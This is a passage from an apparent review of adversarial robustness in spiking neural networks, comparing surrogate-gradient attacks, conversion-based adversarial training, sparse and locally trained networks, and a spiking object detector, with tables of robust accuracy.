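| Adversarial training with early-stopped attacks | SEW-ResNet-18 | 73.2% | 33% | 20% |
| HIRE-SNN | VGG-16 | 89.0% | 61% | 1% |
| Temporal information concentration | ResNet-19 | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

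The last two methods in the table, HIRE-SNN and temporal information concentration, were designed for spiking networks. HIRE-SNN varies the noise added to the input over time during training, and temporal information concentration controls how information is spread over the time steps. Networks using either method had little robustness against the strongest surrogate. Networks using the two methods borrowed from conventional networks were more robust, but their clean accuracy was considerably lower.

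SNN-RAT kept some of its robustness under stronger attacks. Its developers reported 21.2% accuracy for a VGG11 on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced that figure, then lowered it to 13.5% by trying all 19 surrogates. A stronger attack, which targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, lowered accuracy to 7.7%. For a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the corresponding accuracies were 11.3%, 7.8% and 4.7%.

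Rate-based attacks treat each neuron's average firing rate as a smooth quantity and calculate the gradient from layer to layer, instead of following every spike through time. Under a 20-step version of one such attack, which Bu and colleagues introduced in 2023, the SNN-RAT VGG11 scored 18.0%. The 19-surrogate attack lowered this to 10.1% and was also stronger against the other networks in that CIFAR-10 comparison.

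Other attacks choose the surrogate as they run. At each step, Xu and colleagues' attack uses whichever surrogate raises the loss most, and it can combine gradients from several networks. They found it about three times as effective as Auto-PGD on groups of adversarially trained spiking networks. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports 100% success on ImageNet with an attack that doesn't require knowing which surrogate the network was trained with.

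The same paper attacks binary images from event cameras, where gradients often vanished in earlier methods. It combines gradients with finite differences, which measure the effect of a trial change, much as the greedy search did in 2018. On an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 82% of the time while changing only 0.24% of the pixels. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) also attacks spikes directly and reports better results than earlier gradient-based attacks on spikes. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) changes the timing of spikes and cites an earlier attack that combines rate and timing information.

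Attacks on networks with random encoding also need to average the gradient over several runs. Özdenizci and Legenstein averaged over only two runs when they attacked a VGG11 with random encoding on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. The VGG11 scored 11.9% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 0.05% for an undefended network that received pixel values directly. More averaging might lower the 11.9%. The same caution applies to newer defences, such as the one in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026).

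### Adversarial training through conversion

Adversarial training worked well in the 2018 network with one weight layer but is much harder to apply directly to a deep spiking network. Each adversarial example requires a backward pass through every time step, and Özdenizci and Legenstein found that training became unstable with larger perturbations. They therefore first train a conventional network adversarially with ten-step PGD, then convert it to a spiking network of the same architecture and fine-tune the weights and thresholds with one-step adversarial examples.

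For a VGG11 on CIFAR-10, this method gave 13.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and all 19 surrogates. Adversarially training the spiking network from scratch gave 6.7%. Starting from an ordinarily trained conventional network gave only 0.7%, even with adversarial fine-tuning. Starting from adversarially trained weights but fine-tuning without adversarial examples gave 10.0%, so most of the robustness came from the conventional network's adversarial training.

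The next table compares the spiking networks with their conventional sources at an attack budget of 8/255. All the networks were trained with a budget of 2/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against changes in the output under attack.

| Architecture and training | Conventional, PGD | Spiking, PGD with one surrogate | Spiking, PGD with 19 surrogates | Conventional, AutoAttack | Spiking, targeted Auto-PGD |
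|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10, standard | 21.2% | 37.4% | 13.2% | 16.6% | 9.2% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 32.9% | 62.0% | 19.7% | 27.6% | 16.1% |
| WRN-16-4, CIFAR-100, standard | 9.5% | 12.6% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| WRN-16-4, CIFAR-100, TRADES | 10.7% | 13.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 5.5% |

Conversion to spikes seems to make every network more robust when the attacker tries only one surrogate, but when the attacker tries 19, every spiking network does worse than the conventional network it was converted from. This comparison is uneven, because the conventional networks face only a single PGD attack. However, they also do better in the last two columns, where they face AutoAttack and the spiking networks face the strongest attack tested on them.

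Stronger adversarial training of the conventional network makes the spiking network converted from it more robust. When Özdenizci and Legenstein trained the conventional network with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and put more weight on robustness during fine-tuning, the spiking VGG11 reached 26.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The conventional network scored 53.4%, so about half of its robust accuracy was lost in conversion.

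The ranking reverses under Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. After 5,000 queries, the spiking VGG11 with standard adversarial training scored 50.2% on CIFAR-10, against 33.0% for its source. But white-box attacks had already reduced the spiking network to 9.2%, so Square Attack missed many adversarial examples. One likely reason is that many small changes leave every spike, and therefore the output, unchanged, so the search can't tell whether they help. The spiking network is therefore harder to attack than its source only when the attacker can query it but doesn't have its weights.

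### Sparse spiking networks

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, extended the conversion method to networks with most of their connections removed. They first train and prune a conventional network adversarially, then convert it and fine-tune only the remaining connections. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of its weights removed, clean accuracy was 89.5% for the spiking version and 92.3% for the conventional one. Their robust accuracies were:

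| Budget | Spiking, PGD | Conventional, PGD | Spiking, Auto-PGD | Conventional, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 69.9% | 79.8% | 62.6% | 79.5% |
| 4/255 | 54.7% | 59.5% | 47.9% | 57.9% |
| 8/255 | 26.1% | 22.2% | 21.1% | 19.3% |

The conventional network is clearly more robust at 2/255, the budget used in training, but the spiking network is slightly more robust at 8/255. This is the strongest white-box evidence for spikes in these comparisons, because the attacker tried many surrogates on the spiking network. However, the spiking network also had 80 extra epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, so spikes may not be the reason for its advantage at 8/255.

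The advantage didn't appear on TinyImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, an unpruned conventional VGG-11 scored 23.5% under PGD. Its spiking version scored 16.4% under the rate-based attack and 8.9% when the attacker tried all the surrogates. The pruned networks showed the same pattern.

Schmolli and colleagues also checked whether more PGD steps made their attack stronger. For a spiking VGG-16 with 30% of its weights removed, accuracy fell from 27.9% with ten steps to 25.4% with 40. Accuracy should fall as steps are added, but the drop suggests that the ten-step results in the table are probably a few points too high.

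None of these conversion experiments varied only depth, so they don't show whether adding layers makes the defence more or less effective.

### Local learning rules

Local learning rules can produce misleading gradients even without spikes. Ordinary training sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Feedback alignment instead uses fixed random matrices for the backward pass. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through a random matrix, and local error learning gives each layer its own loss. A network with a single weight layer has no hidden neurons to train, so this problem arises only in deeper networks.

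In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) tested these rules on LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 71.2% with feedback alignment, 68.2% with direct feedback alignment and 63.2% with local errors. When they built FGSM attacks from each rule's own error signal, the locally trained networks seemed more robust than the ordinarily trained one.

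To find out why, Lin and Sengupta replaced the true weights in the attack's backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time. The attack grew weaker as they replaced more layers. They then copied the locally trained weights into an identical network and calculated the gradient by ordinary backpropagation. An attack using this gradient did much more damage, and they conclude that the apparent robustness came largely from misleading gradients.

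The corrected attack may still underestimate the damage. It uses surrogate gradients for the spiking networks but exact gradients for the conventional ones, which could explain why the spiking networks seemed more robust. The PGD attack took only three steps of 0.07 each. The largest CIFAR-10 budget was about 0.063, so a single step was larger than the whole budget and left little room for refinement.

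### Does robustness depend on the spiking substrate?

Kang and Baek (2026) argue in *Fluently Lying* that adversarial robustness can depend on a network's "substrate", meaning the kind of arithmetic it performs. They studied object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the objects in an image. Under attack, the spiking detector EMS-YOLO kept most of its boxes, but nearly all of them were wrong. The conventional detector YOLOv3-tiny lost almost all of its boxes.

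The attack tried to lower the total confidence of the detections. Accuracy here is mean average precision, a score that covers both finding and labelling objects:

| Detector | Budget | Attack | Detections lost | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 10-step PGD | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 10-step PGD | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 10-step PGD | 29.0% | 92.0% |
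| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 100-step Auto-PGD | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8/255 | 10-step PGD | 99.6% | 95.9% |

Both detectors lost more than 90% of their accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, so the study is about how they fail rather than whether spikes make them more robust. How they fail matters because a safety monitor that only counts detections could miss EMS-YOLO's failure.

But the difference nearly disappears with a stronger attack, and the ten-step attack at 8/255 fails the budget check, because an attacker with that budget could have reused the 2/255 perturbations and removed 75.4% of the detections instead of 29.0%. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients are informative because transferred attacks had no effect, extra steps removed more detections, and an attack on the membrane potentials affected only EMS-YOLO. These results show that the gradients are useful, but the ten-step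 attack evidently didn't fully exploit them.

The evidence that the substrate caused this is also weak. Only one of the four spiking detectors showed the effect, and its main layers differ from those of YOLOv3-tiny in other ways besides using spikes. Kang and Baek acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause from a single model.

Over 20 epochs of adversarial training on a subset of 2,000 images, EMS-YOLO's clean score fell from 0.59 to 0.16, while its score under attack rose only from 0.05 to 0.08. The experiment did not test whether starting from an adversarially trained conventional detector would do better, although that approach worked best for image classifiers.
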